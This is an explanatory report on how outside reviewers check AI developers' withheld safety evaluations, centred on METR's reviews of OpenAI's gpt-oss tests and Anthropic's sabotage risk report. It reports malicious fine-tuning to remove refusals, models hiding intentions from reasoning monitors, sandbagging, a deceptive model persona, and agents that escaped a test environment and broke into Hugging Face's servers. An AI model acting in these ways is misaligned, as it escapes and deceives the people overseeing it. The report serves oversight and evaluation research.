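# Vetted independent reviewers for AI evaluation methods withheld from publication

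## What does it mean to check an evaluation that the public cannot see?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, or how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it. The company that built the model (the developer) usually runs the evaluation itself and publishes the result in a model report or system card. Governments, customers and outside researchers use the result to judge how risky the model is, often without knowing how the developer got it, because the developer has left part of the method unpublished (the withheld method).

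One remedy is confidential review. The developer shows the withheld method to a qualified outside reviewer, who examines it under a nondisclosure agreement and then publishes an attestation, a statement of what the reviewer checked and concluded. The attestation may report only that the reviewer found no material error (limited assurance), or it may directly affirm the developer's claim (reasonable assurance). The developer may have a contractual right to read the attestation before it is published (publication review). The attestation's value depends heavily on what the reviewer did, which can vary widely.

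### What goes into an evaluation

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that someone presents to a model, and the evaluation protocol as the full set of procedures for doing so. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

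A biology test runs roughly as follows. Experts write the tasks, for instance by describing a failed laboratory procedure and asking what went wrong. The evaluator writes the prompt, decides whether the model may search the web or use other tools, chooses settings such as how long it may reason, and turns its safeguards on or off. The model answers, and software saves the exchange as a transcript. A human expert or a second AI model grades the transcript against a rubric, which gives explicit criteria for each score. The evaluator then combines the grades into one number and compares it with a threshold it has chosen to mark danger.

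Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails with a careless prompt may pass with a better one, so weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Evaluators can also make the opposite error by adjusting their prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score, which fits the prompts to those tasks. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and using the rest only for the reported result.

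### A test with two published figures

Suppose a developer writes 200 biology troubleshooting tasks and keeps them secret. Its model attempts each task ten times, producing 2,000 transcripts, and a grader marks 820 of them as passes. The developer publishes only the 41% pass rate and a danger threshold of 50%, so readers don't know how many tasks there were or how many times the model attempted each one.

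Tests of this type are common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card has sections on four biological and chemical tests, three of which have "troubleshooting" in their names. Real reports also contain more than two figures, though less information than one might expect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies these criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, but none included an example question or a full account of elicitation.

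From 41% and 50% alone, a reader cannot tell:

- How large the margin of error is. If the 2,000 transcripts were 2,000 independent trials, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 43%. But ten attempts at one task resemble each other. In the extreme case, where the model either always passes a given task or never does, the developer has only 200 separate results and the interval widens to 34–48%.
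- What the 41% counts. A model that passes every task about four times in ten will solve nearly all 200 at least once in ten tries. A model that always passes 82 tasks and never passes the other 118 gains nothing from trying again. Both average 41%, and the first is the more worrying in the hands of a patient user who can recognise a right answer.
- What happened to refusals. If the model declined 400 of the 2,000 attempts and the grader marked those as failures, it passed 820 of the 1,600 that it really tried, which is 51%. Refusals on this scale do occur. In a laboratory-methods test by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, Claude Opus 4 refused over half the items, yet on the ones it answered it beat the 56.2% of the unreleased model under test. (Those items may have been easier, of course.)
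- How hard the answer format was. Reed and colleagues give the case of a virology troubleshooting test on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When the models had to identify every correct answer, on a slightly different question set, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A 50% threshold falls between o3's two scores.
- Which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards on, and how hard the developer worked at elicitation.
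- Whether anyone read the transcripts. An average can conceal models that found the answers online, misread the instructions or ran on a badly configured server.
- Where the 50% came from. The developer may have fixed it before the test or after seeing the score. And if practising virologists average 30% on the same tasks, a model at 41% is already ahead of them.

### Why developers hold things back

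Publishing the whole protocol would answer most of these questions, but developers have three main reasons not to. Biology tasks with correct answers, and records of prompts that got past a model's safeguards, can amount to instructions for misuse. Published tasks also end up in the training data of later models, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill. Finally, prompts, tools and infrastructure may contain trade secrets. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the first two reasons but does not list trade secrets among the things to withhold. It sorts the recipients of evaluation findings into three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result but nothing that would help a malicious actor. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, may see more under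 suitable controls, and a reviewer belongs in this group. Developers may need everything, including vulnerabilities, so that they can fix the model.

Almost none of the information missing in the 200-task case needs to be secret on these grounds. Knowing the number of tasks and refusals would not help anyone make a pathogen. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants confidence intervals in almost all reports, and it advises evaluators who withhold a dataset to publish how they built and validated it, with metadata and possibly synthetic examples. If a developer published this kind of information, its reviewer would only have to vouch for the tasks, the rubrics and the sensitive details of elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give these withheld details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the model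 report.

### From reading the report to auditing the company

The shallowest outside check is to read the published report and note what is missing, which anyone can do without permission. The STREAM criteria serve this purpose. McCaslin and colleagues state that the criteria grade only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can satisfy them if the developer describes it fully.

In a methodology review, the reviewer studies the design of the evaluation without running it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this as a check on whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test of knowledge about pathogens, for example, may reflect general microbiology more than any ability to make a weapon. A reviewer who had the task specifications, rubrics and statistical methods for the 200-task evaluation could discover that the developer counted refusals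 as failures or tuned its prompts on all 200 tasks. The reviewer would probably miss a bug in the scoring software, because implementation errors show up only when the test is run. The Forum also describes a holistic review, in which the reviewer follows the argument from the score to the decision and asks whether 41% on this test supports a claim that the model is safe to release.

To rescore the evaluation, the reviewer grades some or all of the 2,000 transcripts again and compares its grades with the originals. This works only if the developer has kept the transcripts, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to retain complete logs of both the model at work and any AI grader. A modest rate of grading error could close the gap between 41% and 50%. The original grader failed 1,180 transcripts. If it wrongly failed about 180 of those, some 15%, and wrongly passed none, the true pass rate is 50%. Rescoring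 cannot show how the model would have done with better prompts.

A rerun carries out the same protocol a second time. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls this replication testing, reports that reruns often expose implementation errors, biased scoring and a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. The developer must provide a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and rubrics, and considerable computing time. The Forum acknowledges that perfect reproduction may be infeasible where the techniques are hazardous or rest on company-sensitive intellectual property. Model results vary between attempts, so a reviewer should expect a figure near 41% rather than an exact match. A rerun also repeats any faults in the design, such as tasks that measure danger poorly.

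In a fresh independent evaluation, the outsider brings its own tasks and elicitation, and the developer supplies access to the model. This offers the best chance of finding a danger that the developer's staff did not think to test for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites testing by British and American government institutes that found safety problems which developers then addressed before release. This kind of evaluation is weaker as a check on a result the developer has already reported. If the model scores 55% on the outsider's test, the developer can reply that the outsider wrote easier tasks, and it may be right.

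An audit examines the company as well as the test. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. They want audits to be this broad because risk arises from software, hardware and governance together, and because a model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it. An auditor of the hypothetical developer would ask who chose the 50% threshold, what the company would have done at 51%, and how easily a thief could copy the model. The auditor might never read a transcript, so a favourable audit doesn't imply that anyone has checked the 41% figure.

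### The same tasks or new ones

"Replication" can mean rerunning an evaluation on the same tasks or repeating it with new tasks of the same kind, and the two measure different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A rerun estimates benchmark accuracy, while new tasks check generalized accuracy more directly.

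The model that always passes 82 of the 200 tasks and never passes the other 118 will score exactly 41% on every rerun, which will look like perfect confirmation. A reviewer who wrote 200 new tasks of the same kind could get anything from about 31% to 51% by chance. The developer's safety claim is about biology troubleshooting in general, not just those 200 problems, so the rerun adds very little evidence for it.

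A reviewer can do either kind of replication in private. In open replication, the method is public, so anyone with the skill and resources can attempt it. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a highly detailed report may not let outsiders reproduce every result, because some tests involve private versions of a model or private software around it.

### METR and the word "audit"

Early outside testing of frontier models was informal. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center tested early versions of the model. The team, which later became the non-profit METR, did similar pilot work with Anthropic on Claude. Some observers came to think of METR as an auditor, but its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (May 2024) that it had audited neither model.

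Barnes's reasons mostly concerned the terms of METR's work and its access to the models, rather than the quality of the tests. METR did all the work under nondisclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a decision to release. METR also lacked the access for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the ones they saw. METR had used its own methods on the models, which is one of the deeper kinds of check, but it still could not tell the public on its own authority what it had found. Barnes wrote that third-party evaluators ought to have formal arrangements and access commitments, and that METR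 did not yet have them.

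## What do reviewers do with confidential access, and how do they test what they are told?

By 2025 METR was publishing accounts of its confidential work for developers, two of which describe the work step by step. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, METR reviewed the tests OpenAI used to judge how dangerous they could become, and mostly gave advice on the method. That autumn it reviewed Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR had to decide whether to believe this argument, which rested partly on facts only Anthropic's staff could know.

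### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, retrain it and run it. OpenAI cannot recall it or add safeguards later, so testing only the released version would not show what the model could do after an attacker modified it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI simulated an attack on its model, using a procedure called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. It then made a biology version, which it trained to browse the web and gave expert data on biological risk, and a hacking version, which it trained on cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker with skilled engineers and a large computing budget could raise the model to "High" capability, a level defined in its safety policy, the Preparedness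 Framework, and concluded that such an attacker could not.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the experiments, which they could in principle have done. According to OpenAI, the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so an independent attempt would probably have fallen short of the worst case. That worry is sensible for the training, which is the expensive part, but applies much less to testing the resulting model. OpenAI reports that SecureBio ran its own biological tests on a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, which generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open-weight model without the extra training, and worse than OpenAI's o3.

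OpenAI recruited METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang for the methodology review. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR received an early draft of OpenAI's paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of a fine-tuned model taking the tests. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour.

The results in this first package all came from OpenAI's trial of the method on o4-mini, one of its existing models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends this kind of early review, while the developer can still change the design, and OpenAI did have the recommendations from the review when it ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b. However, a fault specific to the gpt-oss runs would not have appeared in anything METR lists as part of that package.

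### What METR could recommend

OpenAI also set the scope of METR's review. A recommendation counted only if it would improve elicitation or add an evaluation, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. A trial with novices in a real laboratory, for instance, would hardly have fit into that time. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR about actors with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the result.

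Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six proposed further evaluations, one suggested a safeguard and three asked for information. Several dealt with a single test, ProtocolQA, in which the model reads a published laboratory procedure containing a deliberate error, learns what went wrong and must propose a fix. OpenAI's o3, which was already close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If ProtocolQA understated what models could do, much of the case for rating them below High would no longer hold. In OpenAI's version, 19 scientists with doctorates set the human baseline on 108 questions. The median expert scored 42%, and every model scored lower.

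METR marked six recommendations as urgent:

- Check the robustness of ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.
- Fine-tune the model on biology data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely. OpenAI added a set of procedures into which o3 had inserted errors.
- Show how scores change when the model gets more computing at test time. METR found such a plot for one evaluation. OpenAI reports having added plots for both biology and hacking.
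- State what computing, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have. OpenAI defined this in its paper.
- Separate refusals from real failures, before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI published results for a version that it had trained only to stop refusing.
- Give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and justify them. OpenAI did this only in part.

The review led OpenAI to change its tests. The company also built a new troubleshooting evaluation, called TroubleshootingBench in the model card, from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. These procedures were not available online, so they could not have been in a model's training data. Every model scored below the 36.4% threshold, which OpenAI set at the 80th percentile of scores from 12 experts.

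It is unclear how many recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI's totals for all three reviewers also conflict with METR's figures. OpenAI reports 22 recommendations, 12 of which reviewers had marked urgent, and says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six urgent, which would leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or the company and the reviewers may have labelled urgency differently. Neither account lists all 22 recommendations, so readers can't resolve the discrepancy.

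OpenAI explained why it turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to score the model on its best of several attempts in every evaluation, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same safety signal. The third was to compare refusals between open and closed models. OpenAI thought this would be uninformative because its closed models already answered most of the harmless stand-in questions.

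OpenAI lists METR's request for clear risk thresholds as implemented, saying that it clarified its criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR classifies the request as partially addressed. OpenAI had explained that it decides holistically, weighing test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had written down in advance. It did not share the thresholds, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them.

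This gap matters more than the miscount. A reviewer who has seen neither the number nor the date can help OpenAI measure better, but can't confirm that it fixed the threshold before seeing the score, or that the score falls on the safe side of the threshold. METR proposed a workable compromise in which developers could update their thresholds regularly and show the new ones to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

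OpenAI later described the outside experts' role as confirming its claims. METR's public statement covers only the recommendations and how OpenAI responded to them. In it, METR does not say whether it agrees that gpt-oss-120b is below High.

### Anthropic's case about sabotage

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a verdict on Anthropic's full argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument considered nine ways this might happen and relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to hold dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next. METR's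 job was to criticise this argument, and it did not build a rival one.

The review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and its proposed redactions. Anthropic also wanted METR to comment publicly on the redactions. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also shared a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for autonomy. It also let METR speak to Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that had tested an early version of Opus 4.

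### The assurance checklist

Near the start, METR wrote down ten assumptions on which its assessment would depend and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a short explanation. It had used a similar assurance checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a capability under test;
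- it had told METR about any surprising innovation that would affect the model's dangerous capabilities;
- it knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look more honest or harmless than it was;
- nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training, and the company had monitoring that should have caught it;
- METR's access was good enough to get about the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally;
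- it had held back nothing else that researchers would consider essential.

METR published the questions but could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. It asked for more detail on five subjects after reading the answers and the draft report.

| METR asked about | What Anthropic supplied |
|---|---|
| How it checked the accuracy of the monitors that watch the model | Evidence, which METR does not publish |
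| A deceptive persona seen in early versions of the model, and what the company did about it | Evidence, which METR does not publish |
| How it calculated the growth in effective compute between models | A little on the method at first and more later |
| How much training pressure might have affected the model's written reasoning | A correction to its earlier answer |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it | A statement that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage |

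The fourth question was the most valuable. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them, which gives the monitor less evidence. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The original answer reflected internal miscommunication about training. Anthropic revised parts of the risk report and later published more about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

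This error emerged because a reviewer asked the company to show its grounds for a checklist answer that the company probably believed. Careful reading would not have exposed it, because the draft and the answer agreed.

The correction also contributed to METR's main disagreement with the report. Anthropic had argued that any deception on a complex task would leave traces in the model's reasoning. METR thought a model might pursue a bad goal more or less by instinct, without stating it, and that this was more plausible if training had discouraged the model from stating such things. It also thought Anthropic had underestimated how much a model's ability to recognise a test could distort the results. Both points slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 had limited capabilities and earlier models had given no cause for alarm.

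An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, and the final review lists three significant and nine minor issues. METR did not label any of the remaining issues "critical", its term for issues likely to affect the main conclusion.

### What METR could not verify

METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach a model's level of performance with unchanged algorithms, so it roughly measures the size of the step from one model to the next. Part of the case for Opus 4 was that it was not a dramatic step up from earlier models, which had appeared harmless. If Anthropic underestimated that step, experience with those models is weaker evidence about Opus 4.

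The public cannot see the estimates either. METR judged that these figures and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redacted material that bore on its assessment. METR therefore had to rely on the company for one of the few points on which readers depended on its access. To its credit, METR says this plainly in its appendix.

METR also had limited means of checking Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to compare what they believed with what the company had written. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR was free to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

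### Has the reviewer seen everything?

A reviewer can test what it receives but will find it much harder to notice what is missing, because a file with one awkward memo removed looks complete from outside.

The checklist is a partial answer. Auditors call statements of this kind written representations. Without one, a developer that keeps quiet about an awkward fact has told no lie. Once it has confirmed in writing that it is withholding nothing essential, its silence makes the statement false, and somebody inside the company has to be willing to put that on record. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, which would give many people the chance to spot a mistake. (This conflicts slightly with the interviews, for which METR wanted people who had not read it.)

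But a representation covers only what the person answering knows. METR worded several of its assumptions in terms of what is "known", and it had little choice, because no company can vouch for facts it has not discovered. Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure was also a representation, and a reviewer that accepted the completed checklist without further checks would have based its conclusion on that mistake.

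Interviews can reach people whose knowledge never made it into the official answer, but one interview is a very small sample. Suppose that 40 employees know a training programme well and four of them know something that contradicts the checklist. Interviewing one employee at random gives a 10% chance of reaching one of the four, and interviewing ten raises it to 70%. Learning what they know also depends on their speaking frankly and the reviewer asking about the right thing. METR's candidates also came partly from an open call, and employees with something uncomfortable to report may be either less or more likely than others to volunteer.

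Whistleblowing channels can bring up a fact that no reviewer thought to ask about, but METR learned about this one from Anthropic, which operates it. Anthropic's statement that it had received no relevant reports is useful, and it would be a serious matter if it were false. But it does not cover an employee who was afraid to report, or one who did not know that a routine fact about training contradicted an answer given to METR. A reviewer would learn more if employees could contact it directly and the company promised not to retaliate.

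All these checks are better at catching mistakes than lies. A developer determined to mislead could prepare its answers carefully, leave out a document, and steer the reviewer towards staff who don't know about the problem. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it had little reason to, since both it and METR thought Opus 4 was too weak to be a serious danger. A developer has more reason to mislead when a model may be dangerous, because a truthful answer could prevent its release. Brundage and colleagues account for this when they grade audits by AI Assurance Levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand deception by the company.

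### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff also need to know that they are allowed to talk to a reviewer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the same safety team.

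OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers. It did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

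Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their version of events. They say Korbak made every effort to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. They say he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed and believed that senior staff supported him. Wang's case did not involve outside reviewers. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening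 a sensitive message.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The letter is far more detailed than anything OpenAI has published, but it comes from people with an obvious stake, and the company may have evidence that it cannot properly release. By the researchers' own account, only one of the three dismissals was over contact with a reviewer. The episode therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes people for helping METR.

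Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the firing is still bad for reviewers. Staff who stayed at OpenAI know that the company fired METR's main technical contact a few weeks after METR's report came out, and they have heard him say that his contact with METR was the reason. Many would now hesitate to volunteer an awkward fact. Korbak and colleagues say this chilling effect has already begun, but their only evidence is their own impression. They also ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which seems right whichever side one believes. If the company sets the rules before a review starts, including what staff may disclose and to whom, employees can answer reviewers' questions without guessing what is allowed, and the company can point to a specific breach if one occurs.

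### Working inside the company

The fired employees who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify cutting back reviewers' access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had not abandoned its safety commitment. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

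Such access addresses missing information more directly than a checklist does, because a reviewer who can search internal documents and talk to staff daily depends less on the developer to decide what is relevant. Anthropic made a similar promise, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

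METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared two weeks later, the reviewers also had extensive other non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different subjects, so the better access may not fully explain the disagreement, but that kind of disagreement is hard to reach from the developer's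 own write-up.

Confidential access does not always make the answer clearer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied this review, reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

OpenAI's version began in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors, so the dismissals did not end its work with METR. The protocols include sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes, both of which the October quarrel had shown to be necessary. One pilot is close to a pure methodology review. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on the scope and quality of the company's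 internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception and manipulation.

This probably falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes "scoped rules of access" for its team of six, who will spend four months at the company. But OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers should be able to learn what its team could not examine.

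## How can a withheld evaluation be rerun without releasing it?

A reviewer embedded in a company, as Apollo's team will be at OpenAI, could rerun a withheld test without the test leaving the company. The developer could also send the protocol to the reviewer's own secured machines, run the test while the reviewer watches, or give both the test and the model to a neutral host.

| Arrangement | What it reveals | What the reviewer must still trust |
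|---|---|---|
| Reviewer works on the developer's premises | The reviewer can see the whole protocol but takes nothing away | That the developer's machines run the model and code the developer names |
| Reviewer runs the protocol on its own machines and queries the model remotely | Tasks, prompts and rubrics leave the developer's control | That the model answering is the one the developer tested |
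| Reviewer watches the developer run the test | Only what appears on the screen | Everything behind the screen |
| Neutral host runs test and model together | The host holds both, and the reviewer may see only the score | The host, and that the developer gave it the right model |

Other industries already have safeguards for outsiders working on a company's premises. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list document rooms, escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file a visitor opens. On-site review also suits tests that need the developer's infrastructure. OpenAI argued that few outsiders could repeat its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, but a reviewer using OpenAI's own machines might have been able to.

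A reviewer that uses its own machines controls the prompts and the scoring, so the developer cannot quietly adjust either. But the model normally stays with the developer, which wrote the tasks and can recognise them as they arrive. A dishonest developer could route them to a weaker model or play back stored answers. Giving the reviewer the model's weights (its trained parameters) would rule this out. However, except for open-weight models, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's weights in readable form to keep its questions secret.

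Having the reviewer watch a rerun is probably the cheapest option, but it is certainly the weakest check. The reviewer can strengthen it by choosing tasks at random on the day and grading the answers itself.

A neutral host can run the evaluation instead of the developer, but the developer has to give the host the model's weights, which are valuable and could be dangerous if stolen. A similar arrangement already works in French economics, with confidential records instead of a model.

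### How economists certify results from confidential data

CASD, France's secure data centre, lets researchers analyse confidential official records inside a protected computing environment. Readers of the resulting articles cannot check the numbers because they cannot see the records. Since 2019, researchers have been able to ask cascad, a non-profit certification agency, to check the numbers instead.

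Cascad's reviewer first needs authorisation, notably from the national committee on statistical secrecy, and then runs the researcher's own code on the original data in a secure environment separate from the researcher's. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, the test is only whether the code and the confidential data reproduce the results in the article's tables and figures. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, so the scheme works on a small scale.

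The American Economic Association's data editor has a team that reruns authors' code before the association's journals publish their papers. When the data are confidential, the team may not have access to them. Cascad can help such editors by supplying a reviewer who can access the French records. *The role of third-party verification in research reproducibility*, by one of cascad's founders, presents the agency as a complement to journals' own teams. It adds that researchers can seek a certificate before submitting a paper, to signal that their work is reproducible.

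*Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* explains that the reviewer applies the same methodology to the same data. The certificate therefore doesn't cover whether the methodology is sound, whether the records contain errors, or whether the article's conclusions follow from its tables. Suppose an economist measures the effect of a tax cut by comparing firms that received it with firms that were already growing more slowly. The estimate will be inflated, but the code will reproduce it exactly and the article will earn its certificate.

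AI developers could copy the procedure fairly easily, but its independence would be harder to reproduce. CASD holds the data and has no stake in whether a particular article is right, and a public committee decides whether the reviewer gets access. An AI developer usually owns the model, the test and the computers, and it decides who can use them.

### How much access a rerun needs

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, each of which combines access to the model, information about it and time:

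- **AL1.** The evaluator can query the model, read its written reasoning, switch safety filters on and off, and use versions without safety training. About its own tests, the developer supplies only general assertions, which may be yes-or-no answers.
- **AL2.** The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, change how it selects each word and see the probabilities behind its choices. The developer describes its test methods in detail and discloses settings such as sampling parameters.
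- **AL3.** The evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal workings. The developer also hands over full internal reports and transcripts, and explains the design of its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

A rerun needs little more than AL1 access to the model, because the reviewer only has to ask the same questions under the same settings. But it needs AL3 information, because a missing prompt or a different scaffold can change the score. A developer could grant deep access to the model's internals and still make a rerun impossible by withholding the scoring rules. Charnock and colleagues say that companies need not offer the same level on every dimension, so a developer could choose the combination that a rerun requires.

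The reviewer also needs the same version of the model, even after the developer has replaced it. Charnock and colleagues call this stable access and consider it important for independent replication. They also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week may be enough to rerun finished code, but it leaves little time to find out why two scores differ.

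### Fixing the protocol with a hash

Technical evidence can replace some of the trust described in the table, and the simplest kind is a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that identifies it. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or construct a second file that produces the same string.

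A developer can publish the hash of its protocol before testing and keep the protocol secret. A reviewer who later receives the protocol computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the developer has not changed any task, rubric or threshold since publishing the hash. If the secret is short, such as a single threshold, anyone could hash every value from 0% to 100% and look for a match. The developer should therefore add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and give the reviewer that string as well.

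Publishing a hash of a file takes almost no effort. OpenAI told METR that it had pre-registered its thresholds. If OpenAI had published a hash of the file containing them at the time, it could later have shown METR the file and proved that the thresholds were at least as old as the hash.

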